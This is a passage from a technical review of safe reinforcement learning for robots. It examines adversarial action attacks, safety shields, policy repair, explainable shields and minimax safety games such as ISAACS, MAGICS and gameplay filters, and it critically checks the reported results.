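Tessler and colleagues compare this replacement attack to a sudden push. They also define an attack that blends the task policy's action $a$ with the adversary's action $\bar a$ at every step, so that the robot executes $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. This is more like a constant force, such as extra weight. Suppose the task policy steers 10 degrees left to clear a table, the adversary steers 30 degrees right, and α is 0.25. Under replacement, the robot steers correctly on about three steps in four and swerves towards the table on the rest. Under blending, it drives straight ahead on every step. The swerve might be easier for a shield to recognise than the small, persistent error, but AdvEx-RL and xSRL were tested only against replacement.

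Tessler and colleagues define an adversary that looks for the most harmful policy when it controls only a share α of the steps. AdvEx-RL's adversary trained with full control, which could make it a weaker attacker at low rates. For example, it may try to steer the robot into a table three steps away, but at an attack rate of 25% it has only a 1 in 64 chance of controlling all three steps. An adversary trained with partial control might instead steer the robot towards places where a single false command causes a crash.

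### Scoring an attacked run

Rahman and colleagues score each run in two ways. Safety(%) measures how long the agent lasts before a violation:

$$\text{Safety}=\begin{cases}100\times F/T_{\max} & \text{if the run ends in a violation}\\ 100 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here F is the number of steps before the violation and $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length of a run. If a run can last 100 steps and the robot hits a table at step 90, the run scores 90%. A robot that did this in every run would average 90%. So would a robot that crashed immediately in a tenth of its runs and never in the others, although it would have only a tenth as many collisions.

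An average of 75% means that at least a quarter of the runs ended in a violation, because a violation can take at most 100 points off a run. If the violations came halfway through on average, half of the runs ended in one.

Success-safety(%) multiplies the safety score by a fraction for progress towards the goal:

$$\text{Success-safety}=\frac{D_{\max}-D}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}\times\text{Safety}$$

$D$ is the agent's distance from the goal when the run ends, $D_{\max}$ is the greatest possible distance, and $D_{\min}$ is the distance that counts as arriving. For the robot crossing the room, $D_{\max}$ might be 10 metres and $D_{\min}$ might be 1 metre.

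| How the run ends | Safety | Success-safety |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives 1 metre from the door | 100% | 100% |
| Stops safely 5.5 metres from the door | 100% | 50% |
| Hits a table at step 90, 2.8 metres from the door | 90% | 72% |
| Hits a table at step 10, 7.3 metres from the door | 10% | 3% |

The combined score ranks a run that ends in a late crash above one that ends in a safe stop, though most owners of an expensive robot would prefer the safe stop. Neither score distinguishes dangers that the critic missed from rescues that the safety policy failed to complete. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that tests of shields and similar defences report response times, false alarms, safety margins and recovery success as well as task success.

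### AdvEx-RL's results

Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL on a maze and two navigation tasks from Recovery RL's experiments, and on tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated environments with hazards. They compared it with seven other methods: plain soft actor-critic, the model-free version of Recovery RL, and the five single-policy methods that Thananjeyan and colleagues had used for comparison. Each result is an average over 100 runs. Because every score lies between 0 and 100, the standard error of each average is at most 5 points, so small gaps between methods could be due to chance.

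Without an attack, all the comparison methods were very safe. Most became much less safe as the attack rate rose, and the adversary's actions did more harm than random ones. AdvEx-RL did best, with Recovery RL second, particularly at high attack rates. Rahman and colleagues suggest that Recovery RL benefited from its recordings of unsafe behaviour. Plain soft actor-critic also held up reasonably well, which they attribute to the algorithm's default robustness.

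Another test combined attacks on the agent with changes to the environment. In one of the navigation tasks, properties such as air resistance and noise varied ten times as much as in training. All the methods became less safe, but AdvEx-RL remained the safest.

A change like this can cause a shield to make mistakes even without an attack. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a critic that scores only states, and so needs a model to predict where an action will lead, with one that scores the state and action together. The state-action critic did better under external pushes and changed conditions. When the model no longer matched the environment, the shield with the state-only critic could intervene needlessly or miss an imminent failure. AdvEx-RL's critic also scores the action directly, so it avoids this weakness,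 but it learned its scores under the original conditions.

Rahman and colleagues summarise the results as a minimum safety score above 75% and a minimum success-safety score above 80%. These figures are odd together because, if the progress fraction never exceeds 1, the success-safety score in any setting is at most the safety score there. The lowest success-safety score then cannot be higher than the lowest safety score.

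Both statements could be true if the minimum was above 80%, since that is also "over 75%". The two minima might also come from different sets of tests. The paper's abstract suggests this, since it links a safety figure of over 75% to the changed environment, although it calls the figure an average.

The success-safety score could also exceed the safety score if the agent finished closer to the goal than $D_{\min}$, because the fraction in the formula would then be greater than 1. But with limits of 10 metres and 1 metre, a safety score of 75% would give a success-safety score of 80% only if the robot finished within about 0.4 metres of the door on average, crashes included, which is hard to believe of an agent under attack.

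### Finding and patching weak points with xSRL

AdvEx-RL's tests measure how safe an agent is without giving its developer much idea of where it fails. With xSRL, Shefin and colleagues turn the attack into a debugging procedure for a finished agent:

1. Record 500 runs of the agent and summarise them as a graph. Each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow is an action with the probability of where it leads. The nodes also carry average scores from two critics, one for future reward and one for future risk.
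2. Find the high-risk states, where an action that the agent chooses has a risk score above a threshold.
3. Record another 500 runs in which an adversary takes over in a set share of those states, then draw a new graph and compare it with the original.
4. Attach a safety policy and a shield without retraining the agent.
5. Repeat the attack and draw the graph again. Labels on the arrows now indicate whether the task policy or the safety policy made most of the decisions there.

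The graph comes from CAPS, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers. CAPS also describes each node in English, using phrases the user supplies. xSRL adds the two scores and the labels.

The search for high-risk states can miss states where an attack would cause harm. Its critic estimates the risk if the task policy continues alone, so a state scores low if the agent handles it well. For example, a robot that has learned to drive quickly and accurately through a narrow gap between two tables may get a low risk score there, even though a single false steering command would cause a crash. An attack confined to the high-risk states would then not be tested in the gap.

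Shefin and colleagues report that the attack reduced an unpatched soft actor-critic agent's safety by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%. The rate is the share of high-risk states attacked, so the adversary may have controlled far fewer than half of all time steps. If the agent scored close to 100% without the attack, its average fell to about 28%, and at least 72% of its runs ended in a violation. The exact source of the 72% figure is unclear, because the description of this experiment lists attack rates of 0, 25, 75 and 100%, but not 50%.

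The result is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 tests, in which soft actor-critic was reasonably safe under attack in the same navigation task. Concentrating attacks on high-risk states can't easily explain the difference, since an adversary that controls half of all steps also controls about half of the steps in those states. The two groups of tests may have used differently trained agents, or the description "reasonable" may have overstated soft actor-critic's safety.

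Shefin and colleagues then compared three defences under the same attack. They attached AdvEx-RL's safety policy and Recovery RL's model-free one to the agent, and tested an agent trained with SQRL, which has no separate safety policy. The agent with AdvEx-RL's safety policy was the safest and lost little safety at any attack rate, while the unpatched agent was the least safe. With Recovery RL's patch, the task policy took most of the actions because the risk estimates were low. The ranking may therefore depend as much on how readily each shield intervened as on the quality of the safety policies.

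### How accurate the graphs were

A developer who relies on xSRL's graphs needs them to match the agent's behaviour. To test whether they do, Shefin and colleagues ran each agent for about 2,000 steps and averaged the results over five graphs per agent. They measured how often a graph correctly predicted the action and the policy in control, and how far its reward and risk scores were from the critics' estimates, both as percentages.

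| Agent | Action predicted | Policy predicted | Reward error | Risk error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, no attack | 63.4% | – | 30.4% | 44.5% |
| Unpatched, 50% attack | 42.8% | – | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| AdvEx-RL patch | 34.3% | 59.2% | 32.6% | 33.2% |
| Recovery RL patch | 31.7% | 94.7% | 27.4% | 48.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | – | 25.6% | 62.8% |

The graphs mispredicted about two in three actions of the patched agents, which are the ones a developer most needs to inspect after an attack. A graph that always named the task policy would score well when that policy takes most of the actions, so the 94.7% for Recovery RL is weaker evidence than it seems. The 59.2% for AdvEx-RL is not much better than choosing between the two policies at random. Under attack, the error in risk estimates was below 33.5% only for the agent with AdvEx-RL's patch, although Shefin and colleagues state this limit in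 their introduction without that restriction.

### Whether people could understand the patched agents

Rahman and colleagues had already tested a simpler version of these graphs with 41 online workers. More than 80% correctly predicted the agent's actions in each of three situations, and about 73% understood how the safety policy protected the agent overall. Far fewer could explain why the agent failed under attack without the patch and succeeded with it. The study had no comparison group that was given a different explanation.

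Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people for a larger study and divided them into nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of the three defended agents with one of three explanations: reward and risk scores at selected moments (a "local" explanation), a CAPS graph without scores, or an xSRL graph with both scores. Participants had to say what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

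For the defended agents, participants answered 68.9% of these questions correctly with local scores, 73.7% with the CAPS graph and 77.4% with xSRL. The two graphs differ by 10 correct answers out of 270, or about one standard error, so the difference could easily be chance. For the attacked agents without a defence, participants answered 60.4% correctly with either graph and 48.1% with local scores. The evidence favours showing people a graph, but it doesn't establish that xSRL's additions make the graph easier to understand.

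In their detailed results, Shefin and colleagues give an accuracy of 40.2% for Recovery RL with the CAPS graph, which must be a mistake because 30 people answering three questions each cannot produce that percentage. The overall average implies 61 correct answers out of 90, or 67.8%.

In a final question, participants chose which of two agents, one vulnerable and one patched, was safer under the same attack. The table shows the share of each group who chose correctly.

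| Defence | Local scores | CAPS graph | xSRL graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEx-RL | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| Recovery RL | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL | 77% | 80% | 83% |

Only 12 of the 30 people who saw local scores for AdvEx-RL picked the safer agent. A group guessing at random would do that badly or worse about 18% of the time, so the result is compatible with guessing. It is still striking, because AdvEx-RL's patch was the safest of the three under attack. The choice of states may partly explain the result, since the researchers showed participants those with the highest risk scores, where the patched agent looked most endangered.

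Across all three defences, 84% of people given the CAPS graph and 81% of those given xSRL chose correctly. Many may not have needed the explanation, because before answering they had watched a video of the attacked agent failing without a defence and another of it succeeding with one. A group that saw only the videos would have shown how much the explanations added.

### The attacker in these tests

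xSRL attacks with the adversary from AdvEx-RL, and AdvEx-RL's safety policy learned to act as differently from that adversary as possible. Recovery RL and SQRL had no such preparation. The comparison is therefore a little like testing three students on an exam that only one of them has seen. It shows that AdvEx-RL's patch can stop the adversary it trained against, but it cannot show which patch would do best against another attacker.

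The main account of the 2023 tests names the attack but not the adversary that carried it out. The obvious candidate is AdvEx-RL's own adversary. If Rahman and colleagues used it, the shield also had an advantage, because it blocks actions that the adversary's critic scores as dangerous, and the adversary learned to choose actions that the same critic scores highly. Suppose the available actions near a table score 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.7. The adversary would propose the action that scores 0.95, and the shield would block it. An attacker who knew about the shield would propose the one that scores 0.6, which the shield would allow.

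AdvEx-RL's tests also include random actions and a changed environment, but neither is a substitute for an attack by a separately trained adversary. Random actions don't target any weakness, and the safety policy may already have trained on them, since some of its demonstration runs come from random actions. The changed environment was new to the patch, but its air resistance was not timed to do the most harm.

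Xiong and colleagues came closer to a fair test by searching for new attacks after attaching their patch. They also checked whether attacks on one agent would work on another trained for the same robot with a different algorithm. In one case, with a one-legged hopper, only 13% of the altered states that defeated one agent also defeated the other. A patched agent behaves differently from the original, so attacks developed against the original may also miss the patched agent's new weak points. However, their search after patching used the same method that had supplied their training data, and it altered states instead of actions.

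The results also depend on whether the shield could check the adversary's action before the robot executed it, which neither paper's main text states. In xSRL's tests, the adversary attacked in up to 100% of the high-risk states. If it had acted after the shield, no patch could have helped in those states, yet AdvEx-RL's patch lost little safety. The most likely explanation is that the adversary replaced the task policy's proposed actions and the shield then checked the replacements. Alternatively, the safety policy may have kept the agent out of high-risk states altogether.

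If the same order applied in 2023, five of AdvEx-RL's seven competitors had a disadvantage unrelated to their training. Plain soft actor-critic and four of the single-policy methods have no shield, so the robot would execute whatever action the adversary chose. At a 100% attack rate, this would happen on every step, and all five would behave identically. Their low scores at high attack rates are good evidence for putting some kind of shield between the policy and the motors. Evidence for AdvEx-RL's way of training the safety policy must come mainly from its lead over Recovery RL, which also has a shield and came second.

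### Repairing the agent instead

A patch leaves the flawed task policy unchanged. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes correcting the policy itself. The method searches for counterexamples, which are starting states that lead the agent somewhere unsafe. It trains the agent further until it stays safe when starting from those states, then searches again.

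Simulating a whole run to check every small change to the policy would be slow, so a safety critic predicts the smallest safety margin in the run that follows from a starting state. Training adjusts the policy's weights θ to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{total reward}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat V(s_0)\ge 0\;\text{ for every known counterexample } s_0$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's prediction. An inaccurate critic could approve a policy that still crashes. Before each update to the policy, the method therefore corrects the critic until it gives a negative score to every known starting state from which the current policy fails.

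This process can loop. After the policy changes, the critic may lose what it learned about the old version's faults, and the next update may bring that version back. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this. They can't guarantee that the procedure will finish, but if it does, and the search method always finds a counterexample when one exists, the repaired policy is provably safe from every permitted starting state.

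No learned patch in the tests above offers a guarantee like that. However, the proof assumes that the policy chooses every action and that the environment is deterministic. If malware replaces the repaired policy's command, nothing checks the replacement, so a repaired agent facing action attacks still needs a shield. Repair and shielding can be combined. AdvEx-RL's patch doesn't depend on the task policy and could stay in place after a repair, but xSRL's risk critic estimates risk under the old policy and would need retraining.

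Repair also requires access to the agent's weights, which a buyer of a finished agent may not have. Boetius and Leue leave experiments to future work, so it is not yet clear how often the procedure finishes or how much it reduces task performance.

### Explaining the shield

xSRL's graphs try to summarise everything the agent does. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain only the decisions of the shield, which are simpler. Their shield comes from a known model of the environment. For every state and action, software computes the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The results divide the states into four groups:

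- **Safe:** the risk of every action is acceptable.
- **Critical:** some actions are acceptable and others are too risky.
- **Dangerous:** every action is too risky, but no violation has happened yet.
- **Unsafe:** a violation has already happened.

Decision trees and a diagram show users why the shield blocked an action. First, a tree of yes-or-no questions about features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle identifies the group the current state belongs to. Another tree then shows which actions the shield allows in that group. If the user asks about a blocked action, a diagram shows the most likely ways it could lead to a violation even if the agent did everything right afterwards. In one example, the shield blocked an agent on slippery ice from moving north. The diagram showed routes into a hole with a combined probability of 8%, above the 7.5% threshold.

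Rieder and colleagues measured how compact these explanations were. For a simulated car that could change speed on a three-lane motorway, the shield was a lookup table of size 232,216. A single decision tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The staged version needed 57 nodes to classify the state and about 45 to explain the permitted actions. When the car's speed was fixed, the staged version had almost no size advantage, since the single tree had 18 nodes and its top-level tree had 17.

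These trees classify every state in the model correctly, while xSRL's graphs mispredicted most of the patched agents' actions. But even a tree that reproduces the shield perfectly doesn't show which permitted action the agent will choose. Rieder and colleagues also measure clarity by the size of a tree and have not yet tested the explanations on people. xSRL's study is a reason for some caution, because people given its more detailed graph were no better at picking the safer agent than those given the plain one.

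A shield computed from a model can also avoid the problem of unseen attackers if the model includes the attacker. In the chase from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the designers set the permitted risk of capture to zero, so the agent could focus on its task instead of learning to evade one particular pursuer.

That guarantee covers the pursuer's moves but not tampering with the agent's own commands. Both shields act before the agent chooses an action, so if malware later replaces that action with a forbidden one, the robot will execute it unless something checks the command again.

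## Training the safety policy and its attacker against each other

AdvEx-RL's adversary stops learning before the safety policy starts training. If the two train together, the adversary has to find another way to win each time the safety policy improves. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1950s, when Rufus Isaacs developed a theory of games in which two players steer the same moving system. Control engineers use this theory to define safety under attack.

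### The safety game

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The score is the smallest safety margin l(s) in the whole run, which is negative if there is a violation. At each step, the safety policy picks an action a to raise the score. The adversary then picks a disturbance d to lower it, from a set D that the designer has fixed in advance, such as every shove of up to 50 newtons. If f(s,a,d) is the next state, the best score that the safety policy can ensure from state s is

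$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{d\in D}\;\min\{\,l(s),\;V(f(s,a,d))\,\}$$

This is the minimax Bellman equation, which control engineers call the Isaacs equation. The innermost minimum is the lower of the current margin and the best score obtainable from the next state. The adversary chooses the disturbance that minimizes this value, and the safety policy chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. Without the disturbance d, the equation reduces to the rule used for Chen and colleagues' racing critic.

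The adversary has an advantage because it chooses after the robot. Suppose a robot between two tables can brace against a shove from the left or from the right, but not both. An adversary that sees the robot brace against one side shoves from the other, so the value is negative. If the adversary had to choose first, the robot would always brace correctly. The equation can therefore overstate the danger, since a real attacker may not know what the robot is about to do.

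The robust safe set contains every state with V(s) ≥ 0. From any other state, the adversary can force a violation.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose the robot is in a corridor of five cells, with a table in cell 0 and a wall beyond cell 4. The floor is wet in cells 1 and 2 and dry in cells 3 and 4. At each step, the robot moves one cell or stays where it is. The adversary then shoves it towards the table by up to one cell if the step began on dry floor, or up to two if it began on wet floor. The margin is the robot's distance from the table in cells, or −1 if the robot is in the table's cell.

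The calculation starts with V equal to the margin and applies the equation repeatedly. In cell 1, the robot's best action is to step to cell 2, but a two-cell shove then puts it on the table, so V drops to −1. From cell 2 it can step to cell 3, and the shove sends it back to cell 1, which still has its original value of 1. On the next pass, cell 1 has a value of −1, so cell 2 also drops to −1, and later passes change no values.

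| | Cell 0 (table) | Cell 1 (wet) | Cell 2 (wet) | Cell 3 (dry) | Cell 4 (dry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin now | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| V after one pass | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| V after two passes (final) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Final V without an adversary | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The robust safe set consists of cells 3 and 4. In cell 2, the robot is two cells from the table and is safe if the adversary does not interfere, but the adversary can force a collision in two steps.

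A shield based on this game has to check the proposed action, not just the current state. In cell 3, standing still is unsafe because a shove would move the robot to cell 2. In ISAACS, Hsu and colleagues give a rule that leaves the task policy in control as long as V(s) is at least ε, a threshold usually set slightly above zero. Since V is 3 in cell 3, that rule would allow the robot to stand still. A small ε is enough when time steps are so short that the value can barely change in one step, which is not the case in this corridor.

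Learning algorithms use a discounted version of the equation:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,l(s)+\gamma\,\max_a\min_{d\in D}\min\{\,l(s),\;V(f(s,a,d))\,\}$$

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* that applying this version repeatedly always converges to a single answer, which approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. Any error from the discount overstates safety, because the discount mixes in the current margin, which is never lower than the smallest margin from that point on. Cell 2 scores −0.52 with γ at 0.9 and still counts as unsafe, but with γ at 0.6 it scores 0.68, so a shield would wrongly treat it as safe.

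### ISAACS

The corridor has five states, but the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the machine. The method becomes impractical beyond about six variables. A walking robot may need 36, and even ten grid points per variable would give 10³⁶ cells.

ISAACS replaces the grid with three neural networks: a safety policy, an adversary and a critic that they share. The critic Q(s,a,d) scores an action and a disturbance together, and it learns towards the target

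$$y=(1-\gamma)\,l(s')+\gamma\,\min\{\,l(s'),\;Q(s',a',d')\,\}$$

where s′ is the next state and the two policies supply a′ and d′. The safety policy trains to raise the critic's score and the adversary trains to lower it. Both receive a bonus for varied behaviour, which fades during training. The procedure is:

1. Train a safety policy without disturbances, then train an adversary to beat that fixed policy.
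2. For each practice run, draw an opponent from a leaderboard of past adversaries, favouring those that win most often.
3. After the run, update the critic and the current adversary at every training step, but update the safety policy only at every τth step.
4. From time to time, add the current safety policy and adversary to the leaderboard, play every safety policy against every adversary, and drop the weakest of each.

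The unequal update rates give the adversary time to find weaknesses in a nearly fixed safety policy, which is consistent with the adversary choosing last. The leaderboard prevents the safety policy from forgetting how to resist earlier attacks. If the policy practised only against the newest adversary, it might learn to resist shoves from the left, forget this once the adversary switched to the right, and have to learn it again later.

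Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated car, half a metre long, on a straight road with obstacles. Because five variables describe the car, the researchers could also solve the game on a grid of 91 million cells, which gave them a near-perfect reference. Disturbances could alter the rate of change of all five variables. Policies trained without disturbances, or with random ones, quickly became less safe as the disturbances grew. Random disturbances prepare a policy for average conditions and seldom include the worst sequence. The ISAACS policy trained against the strongest adversary came close to the reference.

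### What the neural networks lose

An exact solution guarantees safety from every state in the robust safe set, against every permitted sequence of disturbances. None of the three networks in ISAACS preserves this guarantee. Hsu and colleagues used their reference solution to measure each network's errors in part of the car's state space.

The critic wrongly classified states as safe at a rate of 1.4% and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%. The safety policy failed from 10.4% of the truly safe states when it faced the reference adversary. The learned adversary was also imperfect, since a simulated run against it ended safely in 12% of the states from which the safety policy could fail.

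For a shield that relies on simulated runs, a weak adversary is more dangerous than a weak safety policy. A weak safety policy makes the simulation predict failure, so the shield intervenes too early, whereas a weak adversary makes it predict success where a better attacker would cause a crash. Hsu and colleagues therefore designed a shield that uses the learned safety policy but not the learned adversary. It simulates the proposed action followed by the safety policy, without any disturbance. It then calculates a tube around this path, containing every position the car could reach under any permitted disturbance while a simple controller steers it back towards the path. The shield accepts the action only if the whole tube avoids the obstacles and the road's edges.

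An accepted action provably leaves the car safe for the length of the simulated path plus one step. If every later check fails, the car follows the path it already has. Safety beyond that point requires the tube to end in a region where a known controller can keep the car safe indefinitely. The proof also depends on a correct model of the car and correct limits on the disturbances.

One experiment compared three kinds of shield from 395 starting states, with the reference adversary attacking. The tube kept the car safe in every run when it looked 50 steps (five seconds) ahead. Simulating one run against the learned adversary kept the car safe in 99% of runs, and checking whether the critic's value was above zero did so in 94%. Raising the critic's threshold to 0.05 also gave 100%, but without a proof. The safety policy could succeed from every starting state, so these figures show how often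 each shield switched in time, not how often the car would be safe overall. Some of the critic's failures at the zero threshold may come from checking the state instead of the action.

### Why joint training can oscillate

Two policies that learn at the same time can chase each other without ever settling. Suppose each has only one adjustable number, θ for the safety policy and ψ for the adversary, and the score is

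$$J(\theta,\psi)=\theta^2+2\theta\psi+\tfrac12\psi^2$$

For any θ, the adversary's best response is ψ = −2θ, which makes the score −θ², so the safety policy should choose θ = 0. But training follows the slope at the current point, which pushes θ away from zero if ψ is held at zero. With equal learning rates of 0.1, θ and ψ circle the solution and move outwards by about 6% per step on average. If the adversary learns four times as fast, they spiral inwards at about the same rate, because the adversary changes ψ quickly enough to lower the score before θ moves much further from zero.

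Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, use the same remedy and give the adversary a higher learning rate than the safety policy. ISAACS gets a similar effect from its unequal number of updates. MAGICS also changes how the critic learns. An ordinary critic reduces its error L for the current policies and ignores the fact that both policies will change in response to its new scores. MAGICS includes that response in the slope:

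$$D_{\omega}L=\nabla_{\omega}L-h_1^{\top}H^{-1}h_2$$

Here ω denotes the critic's weights. The term h₁ describes how changes in the critic alter the direction in which the policies learn, H describes how each policy's gradient depends on both policies' weights, and h₂ describes how changes in the policies affect the critic's error.

Wang and colleagues prove that training converges with probability 1 if it starts close enough to a strict local minimax equilibrium and the adversary learns fast enough relative to the safety policy. At such an equilibrium, the adversary cannot gain from any small change, and the safety policy cannot gain from one after the adversary responds. The proof also assumes smooth functions, noise that averages to zero, and learning rates that shrink on a suitable schedule, with the critic's shrinking fastest. They also show that a fast adversary makes other stationary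 points unstable, so training is unlikely to get stuck at them.

These results are much weaker than a guarantee of safety. Nothing ensures that the networks start near an equilibrium, and an adversary that cannot improve by small changes may still miss a completely different attack. The version of MAGICS based on soft actor-critic also approximates H, which reduces the computation for a critic update from about 10.5 times that of an ordinary update to about 1.8 times.

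To measure the benefit, Wang and colleagues trained controllers to swing up a pendulum and hold it within 10 degrees of vertical while an adversary pushed it. They compared MAGICS with a version that kept only its faster adversary and with a baseline that used equal learning rates. Each controller played 500 games against each adversary. The table shows how often the controller won when both sides trained with the A2C algorithm.

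| Controller | Against MAGICS adversary | Against fast-adversary version | Against equal-rates adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8% | 67.4% | 74.6% |
| Faster adversary only | 36.4% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Equal learning rates | 59.6% | 58.0% | 53.0% |

The MAGICS controller was clearly the best. The controller trained with a faster-learning adversary but without the new critic update did worse than the one trained with equal learning rates, so the theory's most basic recommendation did not help here by itself. The equal-rates controller won more often against the MAGICS adversary than against either of the other adversaries, although Wang and colleagues write that the MAGICS adversary resoundingly defeats the other controllers.

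With soft actor-critic, the algorithm that ISAACS uses, the MAGICS controller's lead over one trained with equal learning rates shrank to between 0.5 and 5.25 percentage points. The improvement was larger for a simulated running robot, where rewards rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500.

Wang and colleagues also trained safety policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with simulated pulls of up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged on the real robot. With MAGICS, it stayed up for all 25 seconds of the test despite a peak force above 120 newtons, while with ISAACS it fell under a weaker peak force. This is more a demonstration than a measurement, because the hand-applied pulls differed between the two policies and Wang and colleagues report no count of repeated trials.

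In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) later used MAGICS to train safety filters for robots that play a touchdown game. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applied adversarial training to filters that correct actions in small steps.

### Gameplay filters

The tube in ISAACS is difficult to use on a walking robot, which has so many variables and ground contacts that a region accounting for every possible disturbance soon becomes too large to be useful. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) instead simulate a single contest before the robot acts. The simulation runs the proposed action and then the safety policy, while the learned adversary attacks throughout. If the safety policy keeps the simulated robot safe, the task policy keeps control. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

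A simulation has to end somewhere, and a robot that is still upright at the end may already be falling. Nguyen and colleagues therefore require the safety policy to reach a target within H steps, here a stable stance that a simple controller can hold indefinitely. This is a *reach–avoid* game. If h(s) is zero or more in the target and negative elsewhere, the value with enough time to play is

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\,l(s),\;\max\big\{h(s),\;\max_a\min_{d\in D}V(f(s,a,d))\big\}\Big\}$$

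The robot succeeds if it reaches the target now or can still reach it later, provided it never enters an unsafe state on the way.

The stable-stance target also improved the safety policy. On the real robot, an ISAACS policy trained only to avoid falling overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone had pulled it. In simulation, a filter that required the stable stance kept the robot safe at every horizon tested. A filter that required only that the robot not fall caused more falls at short horizons than having no filter, because it approved actions that led to falls after its simulated horizon ended.

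Nguyen and colleagues trained their filter with pulls of up to 50 newtons and tested it on two four-legged robots. A run failed if any part other than a foot touched the ground. On one robot, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40, they compared the filter with a shield that used a critic and a threshold. They ran each ten times while a person tugged the robot, and ten more times over irregular ground that the training had not included.

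| Protection on the S40 | Safe runs, tugging | Tugs of up to about 55 N withstood | Safe runs, irregular ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic and threshold | 4 of 10 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 |
| None | 0 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

In the recorded runs, the gameplay filter failed only when the peak force was at least 52.7 newtons, which is above its training range. The critic-based shield failed in a run with a peak of only 40 newtons. Success on irregular ground is encouraging but has no theoretical support, because the adversary never trained with such ground. In successful runs there, the robot took two and a half times as long to reach its goal with the gameplay filter as without protection.

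On the Go2, the gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 8 of 10 runs, including all five with pulls of 50 newtons or less. Both failures came with pulls above 104 newtons, though the robot also withstood one of 215. Without the filter, the task policy failed in every run. But the manufacturer's walking controller was safe in 7 of 10 runs, so a well-designed task policy can be nearly as safe as the patched robot. Nguyen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from small differences because nobody could repeat the pulls exactly.

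The learned safety policy withstood pulls of up to 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction, compared with 43 to 72 for a policy trained with random disturbances. Holding the fixed stance worked better than the learned policy in every direction, withstanding 140 to 174 newtons. The learned policy is therefore more useful for getting a moving robot into the stance than for keeping it there.

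The filter has two weaknesses that a capable attacker could exploit. It tests against only one opponent, and the ISAACS experiments show that a learned adversary can miss attacks that would succeed. The simulation can also take longer than one time step, in which case the filter approves the task policy for a block of several steps. That is reasonable if the task policy behaves as it did in the simulation, but the approval no longer applies if malware substitutes a different command in the middle of the block.

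### Adding task rewards or a verified plan

A safety policy that wins the game is not much use for getting work done, because it maximises its safety margin. In the furnished room, it would stand as far from the tables as possible and never go to the door. Li and colleagues, who proved the result about the discount, also train a policy that earns reward while staying within the robust safe set. This policy can choose any action whose worst-case safety score is zero or more.

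They find the set by repeating two steps. They calculate a policy's smallest margin against its own worst-case adversary, then change its action in each state to the one whose worst possible outcome is best. They prove that the values never fall from one round to the next, so the set of states that the policy can keep safe grows until it is as large as possible. The proof covers a finite number of states and actions. For continuous tasks, they use neural networks. Their printed algorithm gives the safety policy and the adversary the same learning rate, as in the example above that spiralled outwards.

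In experiments, the method had no safety violations against learned worst-case adversaries, while other safe-learning algorithms had many. It also earned similar rewards to those algorithms when nobody attacked. The tests used classic control problems, which are small simulated systems, and adversaries found through training, so the results do not prove that every attack would fail. The method also trains a new task policy, so it cannot protect an agent that has already been trained.

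*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the task policy separate from the safety policy and again offers a proof of safety. It divides the robust safe set into a target region, where a known controller can keep the system safe, and the states from which the system can reach that region whatever the adversary does. A learned policy supplies a path to the target region. Before the system acts, an optimisation program checks a tube around the path, much as in ISAACS, but it also adjusts the corrective controller to get the best worst-case result.

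Conventional filters of this kind have to search for a path, which is computationally much harder than checking one. The learned policy can make mistakes without breaking the guarantee, because a bad path fails the check. But the designer must already have a model of the system, limits on the disturbances, a target region and a controller that works there. Li and colleagues demonstrate the method on one numerical example.

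### Choosing how strong the adversary may be

All these methods need a set D of permitted disturbances, and in the corridor the robust safe set depends heavily on that choice. If the designer assumes that no shove exceeds one cell, even on wet floor, every cell except the table appears safe, because the robot can always step back as far as it was shoved. But a two-cell shove would push a robot from cell 1 onto the table. If the designer instead allows two-cell shoves everywhere, the robot can be forced onto the table from any cell, so the robust safe set is empty. The shield then has no safe action to offer, even when nobody is shoving the robot.

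The set D also determines which kinds of attack the adversary practises. A safety policy trained only against pulls on a robot's body isn't prepared for false sensor readings. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the robot knows its state fairly accurately. They suggest handling moderate errors in the robot's estimate of its state by enlarging D and the set of unsafe states, but larger errors need a different kind of filter.

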